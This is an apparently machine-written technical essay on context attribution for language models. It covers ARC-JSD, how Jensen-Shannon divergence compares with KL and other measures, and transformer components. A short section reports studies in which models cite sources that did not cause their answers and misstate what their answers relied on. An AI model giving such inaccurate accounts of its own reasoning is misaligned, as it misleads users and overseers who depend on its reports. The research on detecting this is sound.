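# Attributing language model answers to their context with Jensen-Shannon divergence and attention-head analysis

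## What it means to attribute an answer to its context

Context attribution is the task of finding which parts of the text supplied to a language model led it to a particular answer. This text, called the context, accompanies a question and might be a set of news articles, a contract or a patient's records. Someone checking the answer wants to know where it came from, and so does an engineer trying to find out why it is wrong. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) formally defines the task as dividing the context into sources, which may be documents, paragraphs, sentences or single words, and giving each source a score for its importance to the response.

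Methods differ in how they compute the scores. According to the short review in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026), some fit a simple statistical model to the effects of many removals, some follow gradients back from the output to the input, and some estimate the effect of removing each part of the context in turn. ARC-JSD, which Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Attributing Response to Context*, works by removal. It also looks for the parts of the model whose outputs changed.

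### One context, one question, one answer

Take a context of three invented sentences:

1. Canberra is the capital of Australia.
2. The city's Wren Street library reopened on Tuesday.
3. The library lends telescopes as well as books.

The question is "What is the capital of Australia, and when did its Wren Street library reopen?" The model answers, "The capital is Canberra, and the library reopened on Tuesday." Both halves of the answer appear in the context. But almost any language model could write the first half without the context, because its training data mention Canberra many thousands of times. The library is fictional, so the second half has to come from sentence 2 unless the model made a lucky guess.

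In retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, a search component fetches documents that look relevant to a question and places them in the model's input. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, described RAG as combining a parametric memory, which is whatever the model's weights store, with a non-parametric memory outside the model. They fine-tuned their models for this purpose, while Li and colleagues paste the documents into an ordinary prompt above the question. Either way, the model can get a fact from its weights or from the documents, and you can't tell from the wording of the answer which one it used. Lewis and colleagues already listed provenance among the open problems.

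### Scoring a fixed answer under two inputs

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Qwen2-7B-Instruct, one of the models that Li and colleagues tested, has a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a next-token distribution, which assigns each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. These probabilities add up to one. To write an answer, the software picks a token from that distribution, appends it to the sequence and repeats the process.

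The same machinery can score an answer that already exists. Write $C$ for the context, $Q$ for the question and $r_1, \dots, r_n$ for the tokens of the answer $R$. By the chain rule of probability,

$$p(R \mid C, Q) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(r_i \mid C, Q, r_1, \dots, r_{i-1}).$$

The software gives the model the context, the question and the whole answer, and records the probability of the actual next token at each position, without sampling. It then deletes a sentence from the context, keeps the question and answer the same, and records the probabilities again. The first pass is the full run and the second is the ablated run. Because the answer is the same in both, the software can align the two runs token by token.

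With made-up but plausible numbers, the example might look like this:

| Answer token | Full run | Without sentence 1 | Without sentence 2 | Without sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Tuesday | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.96 |

If the other tokens stay the same, deleting sentence 2 makes the answer eight times less probable, which lowers the natural log of its probability by about 2.08. Deleting sentence 1 lowers it by 0.01, and deleting sentence 3 doesn't change it. Each entry in the table is one probability from a full distribution over the vocabulary, so a method can also compare the whole distributions instead of the probability of that one token.

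Another approach is to remove the sentence and have the model answer again. The new answer may be worded differently, for example "on Tuesday the library opened again", so someone has to decide whether it is the same answer. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) sample four new answers with a piece of information withheld. They count the information as influential if the original answer agrees with it and at most one of the new answers does. They count it as not influential if three or four of the new answers agree, and they leave a split of two and two unscored. This procedure needs a second language model to judge whether answers match, but it works on models that return only text. Scoring a fixed answer requires the model's probabilities. These are easy to get for a model run locally, as Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Probabilistic Attribution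 For Large Language Models*, but not through a chatbot or a vendor's interface.

Because the answer is fixed, both runs include its earlier tokens in the input. If the answer had continued "so Tuesday is the day to visit", the second "Tuesday" would be fairly probable even without sentence 2, because the model could copy it from the first. Most of the effect in a score for the whole answer therefore comes from the place where a fact first appears.

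### Causing an answer and supporting it

Sentence 1 states that Canberra is the capital, and deleting it changes almost nothing. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) separates two senses of "attribution" that lead to opposite conclusions about whether sentence 1 deserves credit for the answer.

Corroborative attribution looks for sources that support a statement. Its formal definition uses a test that returns 1 if a source corroborates the statement and 0 if it does not. Corroboration may mean an exact match, a valid paraphrase or logical entailment. The test does not depend on the model, so the same sources would corroborate the same answer from a different model.

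Contributive attribution means finding the sources that caused a model to produce a statement, so it is always specific to that model. Worledge and colleagues defined it for training data, where a source's score reflects what would change if the model had been trained without it. In an appendix, they extend the idea to prompts by asking what the output would have been without the source in the context. Cohen-Wang and colleagues adopted this sense of attribution for ContextCite, and ARC-JSD follows them.

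So sentence 1 corroborates "Canberra" but contributes almost nothing to the answer. A sentence can also contribute to an answer it doesn't support. Suppose the model had misread sentence 2 and answered that the library opens on Tuesdays. A corroborative method would find no source, because nothing in the context supports that answer. Removal would still identify sentence 2, which is where an engineer should look. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use a similar misreading to explain why contributive scores are useful.

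Worledge and colleagues also distinguish two ways to measure a source's contribution: by the change in the loss, which for a language model is the negative logarithm of the answer's probability, or by whether the meaning of the output changes. Suppose a model gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometres. The source contributed to the meaning if removing it turns the answer into "At least 3,000 kilometers", but not if the answer becomes "3,475,000 meters", although the loss on the original wording may have changed a lot. Scoring a fixed answer is the first kind of measurement, and the resampling used by Zhou and colleagues is the second.

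Neither shows that the model ignored sentence 1. Zhou and colleagues say their test measures dependence, not internal reliance. In the full run, the model may well have copied "Canberra" from sentence 1 and used its weights only once the sentence was removed. A near-zero score is equally compatible with that and with the model making no use of the sentence.

Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, consider such a low score a defect. They distinguish whether a segment's text contributes from whether the knowledge it carries contributes, and they want a supporting segment to score high even when the weights hold the same fact. This would help a reader decide which sentence to check, since a tool that discards sentence 1 removes the only evidence for "Canberra" in the context. But the low score is correct as a measure of what the answer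 depended on. It measures contributive attribution, and people misread it when they treat it as a measure of corroborative attribution.

### Why the model's own citations do not settle it

Many RAG systems ask the model to cite its sources as it writes, but a cited source may support a claim without having caused the model to make it. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) draws this distinction by contrasting "Could this source support the claim?" with "Did this source cause the claim?" *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) uses the term post-rationalization for cases where the model answers from memory and then cites a document that happens to agree. It reported that up to 57% of citations were of this kind.

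Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, reran the experiment behind the 57% figure with a control the original lacked. In one case, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then took four words from that answer, appended them to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, and asked again with the Ledger article still in place. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon's summary instead. This happened for 14.0% and 14.8% of cited claims on two question sets drawn from Wikipedia, 9.1% on a third, and 2.9% on one drawn from the wider web. The original study counted only the reruns in which the planted words reappeared in the answer, but Khan and Bhuyan found that those words reappear in 60–74% of answers even when nothing is planted. The studies also used different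 models, so the gap between 57% and 14% has more than one possible cause.

The planting test shows that a few matching words can decide a citation, so a citation is weak evidence of what caused the answer. The test does not show that the answer came from memory, because the Ledger article was present throughout and may have supplied the name.

Asking the model what it relied on works no better. Zhou and colleagues had eleven frontier models state what their answers relied on after a user had suggested an answer. Nine of them acknowledged the suggestion in only 1–31% of the cases where it had influenced the answer. GPT-5 mini acknowledged it in 71% of such cases, but also credited the suggestion in 65% of the cases where it had made no difference. The study tested user suggestions rather than retrieved documents, but it gives little reason to accept a model's own account in place of a measurement.

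### The parts of a transformer

Removal treats the model as a box with an input and an output. To ask how a sentence had its effect, one needs names for what is in the box. Nearly all large language models are transformers, and a transformer begins by turning each token into a vector, a list of numbers often thousands long. Each token position keeps its own running vector from the first layer to the last. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call it the residual stream. Every layer adds something to it:

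$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}.$$

Here $x_i^{\ell}$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, $a_i^{\ell}$ is the output of the attention heads in that layer, and $m_i^{\ell}$ is the output of its multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer. The compact form doesn't show that the heads add their output first and the MLP layer then works on the result. It also leaves out a normalisation step, as most work of this kind does for simplicity.

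An attention head moves information between positions. For head $h$,

$$a_i^{\ell,h} = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}^{\ell,h} \left( x_j^{\ell-1} W_V^{\ell,h} \right) W_O^{\ell,h},$$

and $a_i^{\ell}$ is the sum over all heads in the layer. The weights $A_{ij}$ are positive and add up to one over $j$; they fix where the head looks, that is, how much position $i$ takes from each earlier position and from itself. The matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ fix what it copies. Elhage and colleagues stress that the two are separable, and this matters for attribution, because a head can put a large weight on a sentence and copy nothing from it that bears on the answer. In the example, the model has to produce "Tuesday" right after "reopened on". A head at that position might put most of its weight on "Tuesday" in sentence 2 and write a vector that makes the same token more probable.

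An MLP layer processes each position separately, without access to the others. It computes coefficients from the vector at that position, uses them to weight a set of stored vectors, and adds the weighted sum to the stream. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in their survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* that researchers often picture this as a memory in which the first matrix detects a pattern and the second outputs the information associated with it. On this view, MLP layers are a natural place to look for "Canberra".

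After the last layer $L$, the unembedding matrix $W_U$ converts the final vector into one score per vocabulary entry, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p(\cdot \mid t_1, \dots, t_i) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U\, \sigma(x_i^{L})\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the normalisation step. This is the next-token distribution from which the scoring began.

In this layout, only attention heads carry information from one position to another, so any effect sentence 2 has on the probability of "Tuesday" must pass through at least one head. Every component reads a stream that earlier components have written to, so deleting sentence 2 will also change the output of many heads and MLP layers that are merely downstream. A changed output therefore suggests that a component may be responsible for the effect, but doesn't prove it. Elhage and colleagues developed their account on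 models with at most two layers and no MLP layers, and reported much less success in understanding MLP layers.

For any answer, we still need to ask which text mattered and which components carried that text's effect to the answer. Li and colleagues address the first question by deleting sentences and measuring the shift in the next-token distributions with the Jensen-Shannon divergence. For the second, they use the logit lens, which applies the unembedding step to the output of a single head or MLP layer.

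## Jensen-Shannon divergence as the measure of change

Deleting a sentence gives two next-token distributions to compare at each position of the answer, $P$ from the full run and $Q$ from the ablated run. To rank sentences, a method has to reduce each pair to a single number. Li and colleagues use the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) and defend it mostly by pointing out problems with the alternatives. Their defence is only partly sound, and it fails on their own example.

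### Log-probability drop and KL divergence

The simplest measure looks only at the token $r$ that actually stands in the answer:

$$d(r) = \log P(r) - \log Q(r).$$

This log-probability drop is positive if the deletion made the token less probable and negative if it made the token more probable. Summing it over the answer's tokens gives the drop in the log-probability of the whole answer. Deleting sentence 2 from the library example gave a sum of 2.08. Trinh and colleagues explain that AttriBoT, a method that approximates the effect of removing each part of the context in turn, uses this sum as its score.

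The drop ignores the rest of the vocabulary. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence takes in all of it:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_t P(t)\,\log\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}.$$

Each term is the drop for one token, weighted by that token's probability in the full run. KL is therefore the average drop when the answer token is drawn at random from $P$. It is never negative, and it is zero only when $P$ and $Q$ are identical. KL is measured in nats with natural logarithms and in bits with base-2 logarithms, and one bit is about 0.693 nats.

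KL is awkward to use because $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)$ and $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$ usually differ, and neither has an upper limit. A single token with probability 0.3 in the full run and $10^{-12}$ in the ablated run adds 7.9 nats.

### Comparing each run with the average of the two

JSD avoids both problems by never comparing $P$ and $Q$ directly. It compares each of them with their average:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M), \qquad M = \tfrac12(P+Q).$$

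Jianhua Lin introduced the Jensen-Shannon divergence in 1991, in *Divergence Measures Based on the Shannon Entropy*. It is a special case of a family of measures that Sibson had proposed in 1969.

JSD is symmetric because swapping $P$ and $Q$ leaves $M$ unchanged and only exchanges the two halves of the sum. It also has an upper bound. $M(t)$ is always at least half of $P(t)$, so the ratio $P(t)/M(t)$ is at most 2, and no logarithm in $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M)$ exceeds $\log 2$. The divergence is an average of these logarithms, so it is also at most $\log 2$. The same holds for $Q$, so JSD lies between 0 and $\log 2$, which is 0.693 nats or exactly one bit. It equals $\log 2$ only if no token has a positive probability in both runs.

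JSD is also the average amount of information that one token gives about which run produced it. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin to pick one of the two runs, draws a token from that run's distribution and shows you only the token. Before you see it, the chance that it came from the full run is one half. Afterwards the chance is $P(t)/(P(t)+Q(t))$, which is one half times the factor $P(t)/M(t)$. JSD averages the logarithm of this factor and of the matching factor for the ablated run, which gives the mutual information between the coin and the token. A fair coin toss carries only one bit of information, so JSD cannot exceed one bit. Bouke (2026) proves the bound this way in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*.

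Take a vocabulary of two tokens, with $P = (0.9, 0.1)$ and $Q = (0.1, 0.9)$. The average is $M = (0.5, 0.5)$, and

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M) = 0.9\ln 1.8 + 0.1\ln 0.2 = 0.529 - 0.161 = 0.368.$$

$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M)$ has the same value because the two distributions are mirror images, so the JSD is 0.368 nats, or 0.53 bits. Seeing one token therefore removes a little over half of the uncertainty about the coin. The first token's log-probability drops by $\ln 9 = 2.197$ and the second token's rises by the same amount, so $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = 0.9 \times 2.197 - 0.1 \times 2.197 = 1.758$ nats.

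### The case against the other divergences

Li and colleagues argue that KL requires choosing a direction, that this choice can change the ranking of sentences, and that no principle favours one direction for attribution. Liu, Jang and colleagues (2026) make a similar point in *IHDec*, where they use JSD to measure how strongly the system prompt and the user's messages each influence a model's reply, and regard removal as an undirected operation. The objection to KL is weaker than it looks, because the full run produced the answer and the ablated run did not. That is a good reason to average over $P$, which gives the expected log-probability drop.

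A better objection to KL divergence is that it has no upper limit. If a token is likely in the full run but has almost no probability in the ablated run, it can dominate the sentence's score. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026), which compares a model's predictions with and without cues to the user's identity, gives a realistic example. The first token of a culturally specific film title may be quite probable in one condition and almost impossible in the other. Adding the two KL directions together makes the measure symmetric, but it still has no upper limit. Adding a small constant to every probability keeps KL finite, but then the scores depend on the constant.

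Adding any constant to all of the model's raw scores leaves JSD unchanged, because the softmax output stays the same. Li and colleagues also credit JSD with this property, but every measure in this comparison that works on probabilities has it.

Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences, $\tfrac12\sum_t |P(t)-Q(t)|$. It is symmetric and never exceeds 1. Li and colleagues object that it measures how much probability moved but not where it moved from or to, and they give a three-token example to show why that matters.

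The remaining two candidates need a distance between tokens. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest total, over all ways of turning $P$ into $Q$ by moving probability between tokens, of the probability moved times the distance it moves. There is no standard distance between tokens for a vocabulary of 152,000. Counting the characters that must change puts "Paris" closer to "Party" than to "Lyon", which is wrong for a question about cities. If all distinct tokens are equally far apart, the Wasserstein distance reduces to total variation. A distance based on word embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input, doesn't capture how a token's meaning depends on its surroundings. The Wasserstein distance also requires a lot of computation. An exact solution takes on the order of $V^3$ operations for a vocabulary of size $V$, and the usual approximation still needs a table of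 $V^2$ distances, about 23 billion entries here.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) uses a table $K$ of similarities between tokens and computes $(P-Q)^{\top}K(P-Q)$. Li and colleagues raise the same objection to the choice of table. If each token is similar only to itself, MMD reduces to the sum of squared differences in probability. With a full table and a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, MMD takes about $V^2$ operations per comparison, while JSD takes about $V$.

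These are good practical reasons to avoid both. But JSD avoids the choice of a distance only by treating all tokens as equally different. If a deletion shifts probability from "Tuesday" to "Tues", JSD rises as much as if the same probability had shifted to "Friday". The log-probability drop also ignores how similar the tokens are.

Li and colleagues then compared the measures by running the attribution with each one on three question-answering datasets and four models, and plotting accuracy against computation. JSD performed best, but they did not quantify the margin. Wasserstein and MMD would do worse just because they need more computation. KL needs the same amount as JSD, so JSD's advantage over KL must be in accuracy. In discussing the test, they list KL, total variation, Wasserstein and MMD as the alternatives, but not the plain log-probability drop, which is the most important one to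 compare with JSD.

### Their three-token example

Suppose the full run gives $P = (0.52, 0.43, 0.05)$ for the right token, a strong competitor and an unlikely third token. Li and colleagues consider two deletions that each move 0.05 of probability. One moves it from the third token to the competitor, giving $(0.52, 0.48, 0)$, and the right token is still the most probable. The other moves it from the right token to the competitor, giving $(0.47, 0.48, 0.05)$. The competitor is now the most probable token, so a model that always writes its most probable token (greedy decoding) would write the competitor instead. Total variation is 0.05 in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish a deletion that changes the output from one that doesn't.

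Li and colleagues worked out the total variation for both deletions, but not the JSD. When the third token loses its probability, $M = (0.52, 0.455, 0.025)$ and

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{JSD} &= \tfrac12\left[0.43\ln\tfrac{0.43}{0.455} + 0.05\ln\tfrac{0.05}{0.025}\right] + \tfrac12\left[0.48\ln\tfrac{0.48}{0.455}\right] \\
&= \tfrac12\left[-0.0243 + 0.0347\right] + \tfrac12\left[0.0257\right] \approx 0.018 \text{ nats}.
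\end{aligned}$$

When the right token loses it, $M = (0.495, 0.455, 0.05)$ and

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{JSD} &= \tfrac12\left[0.52\ln\tfrac{0.52}{0.495} + 0.43\ln\tfrac{0.43}{0.455}\right] + \tfrac12\left[0.47\ln\tfrac{0.47}{0.495} + 0.48\ln\tfrac{0.48}{0.455}\right] \\
&= \tfrac12\left[0.02562 - 0.02430\right] + \tfrac12\left[-0.02436 + 0.02567\right] \approx 0.0013 \text{ nats}.
\end{aligned}$$

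| Measure | Third token loses 0.05 | Right token loses 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable token | same | different |
| Total variation | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| JSD (nats) | 0.018 | 0.0013 |
| $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\Vert\,Q)$ (nats) | infinite | 0.0053 |
| Log-probability drop of the right token | 0 | 0.101 |

Total variation scores the two changes equally. JSD ranks them in the wrong order, scoring the flip about 14 times lower than the other change, so it does worse than total variation on the example meant to rule total variation out. Of the measures in the table, only the log-probability drop scores the flip higher.

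The reason is the way JSD weighs changes. For small changes,

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q) \approx \tfrac18 \sum_t \frac{(P(t)-Q(t))^2}{M(t)},$$

so the same change in probability counts for more on a rare token than on a common one. When the third token falls from 0.05 to nothing, it contributes 0.0173 nats, nearly all of the 0.018. Li and colleagues criticise KL for its sensitivity to unlikely tokens. JSD has this sensitivity too, but with a cap: a token that vanishes adds at most $\tfrac12\ln 2$ times the probability it had.

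JSD fails the test Li and colleagues chose, which is whether a deletion flips the token, but one can defend JSD by questioning that test. Software that samples its tokens would write a different token about one time in twenty after either deletion. Only greedy decoding makes the flip matter, because one deletion then changes the token and the other doesn't. As a measure of how much a token reveals about which run produced it, JSD is right to score the flip low.

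### How much the failure matters

The example depends on a near-tie between the top two tokens. *ProvenAI* (2026), a system for tracing generated answers to their evidence, contains a proof that narrows the problem. Suppose the full run gives its top token a probability of at least $1-\varepsilon$, with $\varepsilon$ below one half, and that greedy decoding picks a different token in the ablated run. The old top token can then have a probability of at most one half in the ablated run, because another token is at least as probable. So the total variation is at least $\tfrac12-\varepsilon$, and a standard inequality (Pinsker's) gives

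$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) \ge 2\left(\tfrac12-\varepsilon\right)^2.$$

If a model is fully confident in its top token and that token changes, the KL divergence is at least half a nat. If the top token's probability is only 0.52, the guaranteed minimum is 0.0008 nats. At any confidence, the KL divergence can also be well above zero while the top token stays the same.

By the same reasoning, if the full run is certain of its token and the ablated run prefers another, JSD is at least 0.216 nats, twelve times the score of the harmless change in the example. The library answer is a case of this kind. When "Tuesday" falls from 0.96 to 0.12, JSD is between 0.42 and 0.50 nats, depending on where the lost probability goes. There is also some evidence that unlikely tokens do not dominate real scores. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* reports that the top 20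 tokens, out of vocabularies of 33,000 to 152,000, accounted for over 90% of the JSD in the high-divergence samples inspected. However, the misranking in the example happens among low scores, which those samples do not cover.

The strongest claims for JSD concern low scores. Liu and colleagues argue that a low score reliably indicates low functional impact, because JSD limits how well anyone can guess which run a token came from. They write that JSD is a lower bound on the best guesser's error rate. That can't be right as stated, because JSD is largest when the distributions don't overlap, and the guesser then never errs. The correct bound is that the error rate is at least $\tfrac12\left(1-\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{JSD}}\right)$, with JSD in nats. A small JSD therefore means that the two runs are hard to tell apart from one token, but the deletion can still change the text. In the three-token example,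 the best guesser is right only 52.5% of the time after the flip, yet greedy decoding writes a different word.

Li and colleagues suggest flagging an answer as "low-evidence" when every sentence scores below 0.02 bits, which they put at roughly the median noise. If no other token in the answer changes, the harmless deletion scores 0.026 bits, above the threshold, while the flip scores 0.0019, about a tenth of it. It is also unclear how the threshold applies to the published scores, which must be on some other scale. ARC-JSD adds up the JSD of the answer's tokens, so an answer can't score more bits than it has tokens. Yet Li and colleagues list a score of 41.86 for the answer "Amos and Wilfrid Ayre.", which has only 22 characters.

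Near-ties occur in real text. Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*, deleted single words from the reasoning that models write before they answer. In one case, the model's top prediction was "complete", at 14.4%. Deleting "and" lowered this to 8.5%, while "significant" stayed at 12.1% and became the top prediction. The drop in "complete" guarantees a JSD of only about 0.004 nats, though changes in the probabilities of other tokens may have made it larger.

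Jiang and colleagues also note the opposite error, that JSD can be high because probability moved among tokens unrelated to the word the model wrote. They therefore count a word as decisive only if deleting it changes the top prediction and the word the model wrote is the top prediction either before or after the deletion. This ties the measurement to the output, but it misses any shift that doesn't flip the top prediction. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) measures how much a model's answers to physics problems depend on how the problem is presented. It treats flips as a secondary check, both because they miss such shifts and because they depend on the decoding method and the software that extracts the answer. JSD is its other secondary check, and its main measure is the drop in the correct answer's log-probability.

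### Sign and saturation

JSD doesn't show whether a sentence made the answer more or less likely. Suppose the library example had a fourth sentence, "A notice on the door gives the date as Friday." The full run might then give "Tuesday" a probability of 0.60 and "Friday" 0.36, so the model still answers "Tuesday". Without the notice, "Tuesday" rises to 0.96 and "Friday" falls to nearly zero. The JSD is 0.146 nats, high enough to rank the notice among the top sources of an answer that it contradicts. The log-probability drop is $-0.47$, and the minus sign shows that the notice made "Tuesday" less likely.

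Whether JSD's lack of a sign is a fault depends on the question. Jiang and colleagues also score whole responses by the change in average log-probability per token, and they deliberately discard the sign. They want to know whether the response depends on a word, and a change in either direction shows that it does. Someone looking for the source of an answer needs the sign. Trinh and colleagues, who extend AttriBoT, set negative drops to zero and divide the rest by their total. They then treat a segment as support for the answer only if its share is at least $1/k$, where $k$ is the number of segments. Bouke computes both signed drops and JSD to find unsupported sentences in answers, but the default detector uses only signed log-probabilities. It shows the reader the passage whose removal causes the largest signed drop as possible support. ARC-JSD could add a sign to its scores with almost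 no extra computation, because the same two runs supply both numbers.

The upper bound also has a price. In the two-token vocabulary, keep the answer token at 0.9 in the full run and let its probability in the ablated run shrink:

| Answer token in the ablated run | Log-probability drop | JSD (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.20 | 0.368 |
| 0.01 | 4.50 | 0.499 |
| 0.000001 | 13.71 | 0.526 |

Between the last two rows, the answer token becomes ten thousand times less probable, but JSD barely changes. This may not matter much for ranking sentences, since either deletion ruins the answer. It can even help, because JSD limits each token's influence. In a sum of log-probability drops, one token with a drop of 13.71 outweighs six tokens with drops of 2.20 each, so a single extreme token can decide a sentence's rank. JSD's fixed range also makes it useful for comparing changes at different layers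 of a model, which Li and colleagues do when they look for the components responsible.

For ranking sentences, though, the argument for JSD over the log-probability drop is weak. JSD detects changes that the drop misses, because the probabilities of other tokens can shift while the answer token's probability stays the same. But Li and colleagues support their choice by reporting that deleting the sentence with the highest JSD causes the largest drop in the answer's likelihood. They are therefore judging JSD by the drop, and ranking sentences by the drop itself would meet that standard by definition.

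## Removing one sentence at a time

ARC-JSD ranks the sentences of a context by deleting them one at a time and scoring each deletion with Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD). Li and colleagues presented it at ICLR in 2026, after a first version in 2025. The method requires only repeated runs of the model that wrote the answer, without training or gradients.

### The procedure

1. Split the context into sentences $c_1, \dots, c_{|C|}$. Li and colleagues use the sentence splitter from NLTK, a Python library.
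2. Give the model the whole context and the question, and let it write an answer $R$.
3. Record the next-token distribution at every position of $R$. This is the full run.
4. Delete one sentence $c_i$, keep everything else, and score the same $R$ again.
5. Compute the JSD between the two distributions at each position and add up the results.
6. Put $c_i$ back and repeat steps 4 and 5 for every other sentence.
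7. Rank the sentences by their sums. The top one is the method's answer to where $R$ came from.

Li and colleagues leave the earlier answer tokens implicit in their formula. With them written out, the score of a sentence is

$$\mathrm{JSD}(c_i) = \sum_{j=1}^{|R|} \mathrm{JSD}\Big(p(\cdot \mid C, Q, r_{<j}),\; p(\cdot \mid C \setminus c_i, Q, r_{<j})\Big).$$

Within one answer, summing the divergence over tokens ranks the sentences the same way as averaging it, because every sentence's sum covers the same tokens. The rankings can differ across answers, because small shifts add up in a long answer. Fifty tokens that each shift by 0.001 bits add 0.05 bits to the sum, even if the shifts are only noise. Bouke averages over the tokens, which keeps every score between 0 and $\log 2$. The largest of these averages across all removed passages measures how much the answer depends on any single passage.

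Deleting a sentence removes its information and also changes the rest of the context. Every later token moves to an earlier position, and other sentences may become unclear. For example, one of Li and colleagues' contexts describes a supermarket chain, Tom Thumb, in several sentences that begin with "It". Without the text that names the chain, "It" has no clear referent. A sentence's score therefore includes what it contributes to the meaning of the sentences around it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also delete text, but note that a placeholder could fill the gap. This could preserve the positions, but the placeholder would be odd text that may have an effect of its own.

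### Which tokens the score comes from

One of the test questions is "How many wings does a mosquito have?" Given a Wikipedia passage on mosquitoes, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct answers, "A mosquito has two wings." The highest-scoring sentence in the passage lists body parts, including "a pair of wings". Li and colleagues also plotted the divergence for each token in the answer, and it was highest at "two".

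A high divergence at "two" would be expected, because it is the only word in the answer that the model has to get from outside the question. The question already supplies "mosquito" and "wings", so the model can predict most of the answer whichever sentence is missing. "Two" doesn't occur in the top sentence, so the method found a paraphrase that a search for matching words would have missed. The divergence also suggests that this small model couldn't reliably predict the number from its weights alone. Otherwise, the score would have been low, as it was for "Canberra" in the library example.

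The same happens with names. When asked who founded the Burntisland Shipbuilding Company, a model answered that the brothers Amos and Wilfrid Ayre founded it in 1918 as an emergency shipyard. All of this came from one sentence in the context, but the name fragments "Am", "Wil", "Ay" and "re" stood out in the plot, presumably because the names are the hardest part to guess.

Because the score is a sum over the whole answer, a sentence that the model restates at length can outrank one that supplied a single decisive word. To attribute a single claim, one can sum over only its tokens. Cohen-Wang and colleagues define attribution this way for any selected stretch of an answer, holding the earlier part of the answer fixed.

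### Questions that take two steps

A multi-hop question requires facts from more than one place. One example from the MuSiQue dataset asks for the birth date of the person who was part of Ratata, a Swedish pop group. To answer it, one has to find out that the person is Mauro Scocco and then look up when Scocco was born. Qwen2-7B-Instruct gives the right date, and Li and colleagues print these scores:

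| Context sentence | Score |
|---|---|
| Scocco's date of birth | 18.64 |
| Title line of the article on Ratata | 0.24 |
| Ratata's singer was Scocco | 0.11 |
| Title line of the article on Scocco | 0.10 |
| Scocco went solo after Ratata | 0.03 |
| Praise for Scocco's songwriting | 0.02 |

The sentence with the date scores about 170 times as high as the one that identifies the singer, which ranks below even a title line. That low score probably has two causes. Another sentence in the context also links Scocco to Ratata, so the model can still make the connection when this one is removed. The fixed answer also names Scocco before it gives the date, so the model no longer has to identify the singer when it predicts the date.

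In an example from HotpotQA, the text for both reasoning steps scores high. The question asks where the grocery company that owns Tom Thumb is based. Gemma2-9B answers "Boise, Idaho" and then explains that Tom Thumb belongs to a division of Albertsons, a company based in Boise. The text on Albertsons scores 6.73 and the text on Tom Thumb's owner scores 6.14. But much of the second score may come from the word "Albertsons" in the explanation rather than from "Boise". A token-by-token plot would show how much each word contributes.

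Neither example supports Li and colleagues' suggestion that the ranked list could help trace a model's whole reasoning path through a multi-hop question. The scores show which deletions change the model's predictions for a finished answer, and the answer's wording can determine whether an intermediate step appears at all.

### Scores above the limit

The formula can't produce the printed scores. A score of 41.86 for "Amos and Wilfrid Ayre." would require at least 42 tokens if the unit is bits, or at least 61 if it is nats, and a tokenizer splits an answer this short into far fewer.

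Ratata's 18.64 is possible in principle, since that answer is 21 words long. But the two runs' predictions would have to differ almost completely at well over half of those words, including "who was part of the pop group", which the model can mostly predict from the question.

If the code multiplies the sum by a constant, the rankings and the ratio of 170 still hold. If it computes something else, the examples illustrate a different score from the one in the code. Readers can look for the missing factor in the scoring function of the public GitHub repository that Li and colleagues name.

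### Accuracy against labelled sentences

Li and colleagues tested the method on three question-answering datasets. TyDi QA, of which they used the English part, has a short passage for each question. HotpotQA and MuSiQue have multi-hop questions with several documents each, most of them irrelevant. Accuracy is the share of questions for which the top-ranked sentence is one that the dataset labels as relevant. The first version of the paper has one baseline, ContextCite, which fits a linear surrogate model to the effects of 256 random removals. Each cell gives ContextCite's accuracy and then ARC-JSD's, in percent:

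| Dataset | Questions | Sentences per context | Qwen2 1.5B | Qwen2 7B | Gemma2 2B | Gemma2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TyDi QA | 440 | 4.8 | 77.5 / 84.1 | 75.1 / 80.0 | 70.7 / 76.6 | 76.4 / 81.8 |
| HotpotQA | 1,000 | 51.1 | 54.9 / 71.1 | 68.4 / 82.3 | 54.8 / 67.0 | 70.4 / 79.4 |
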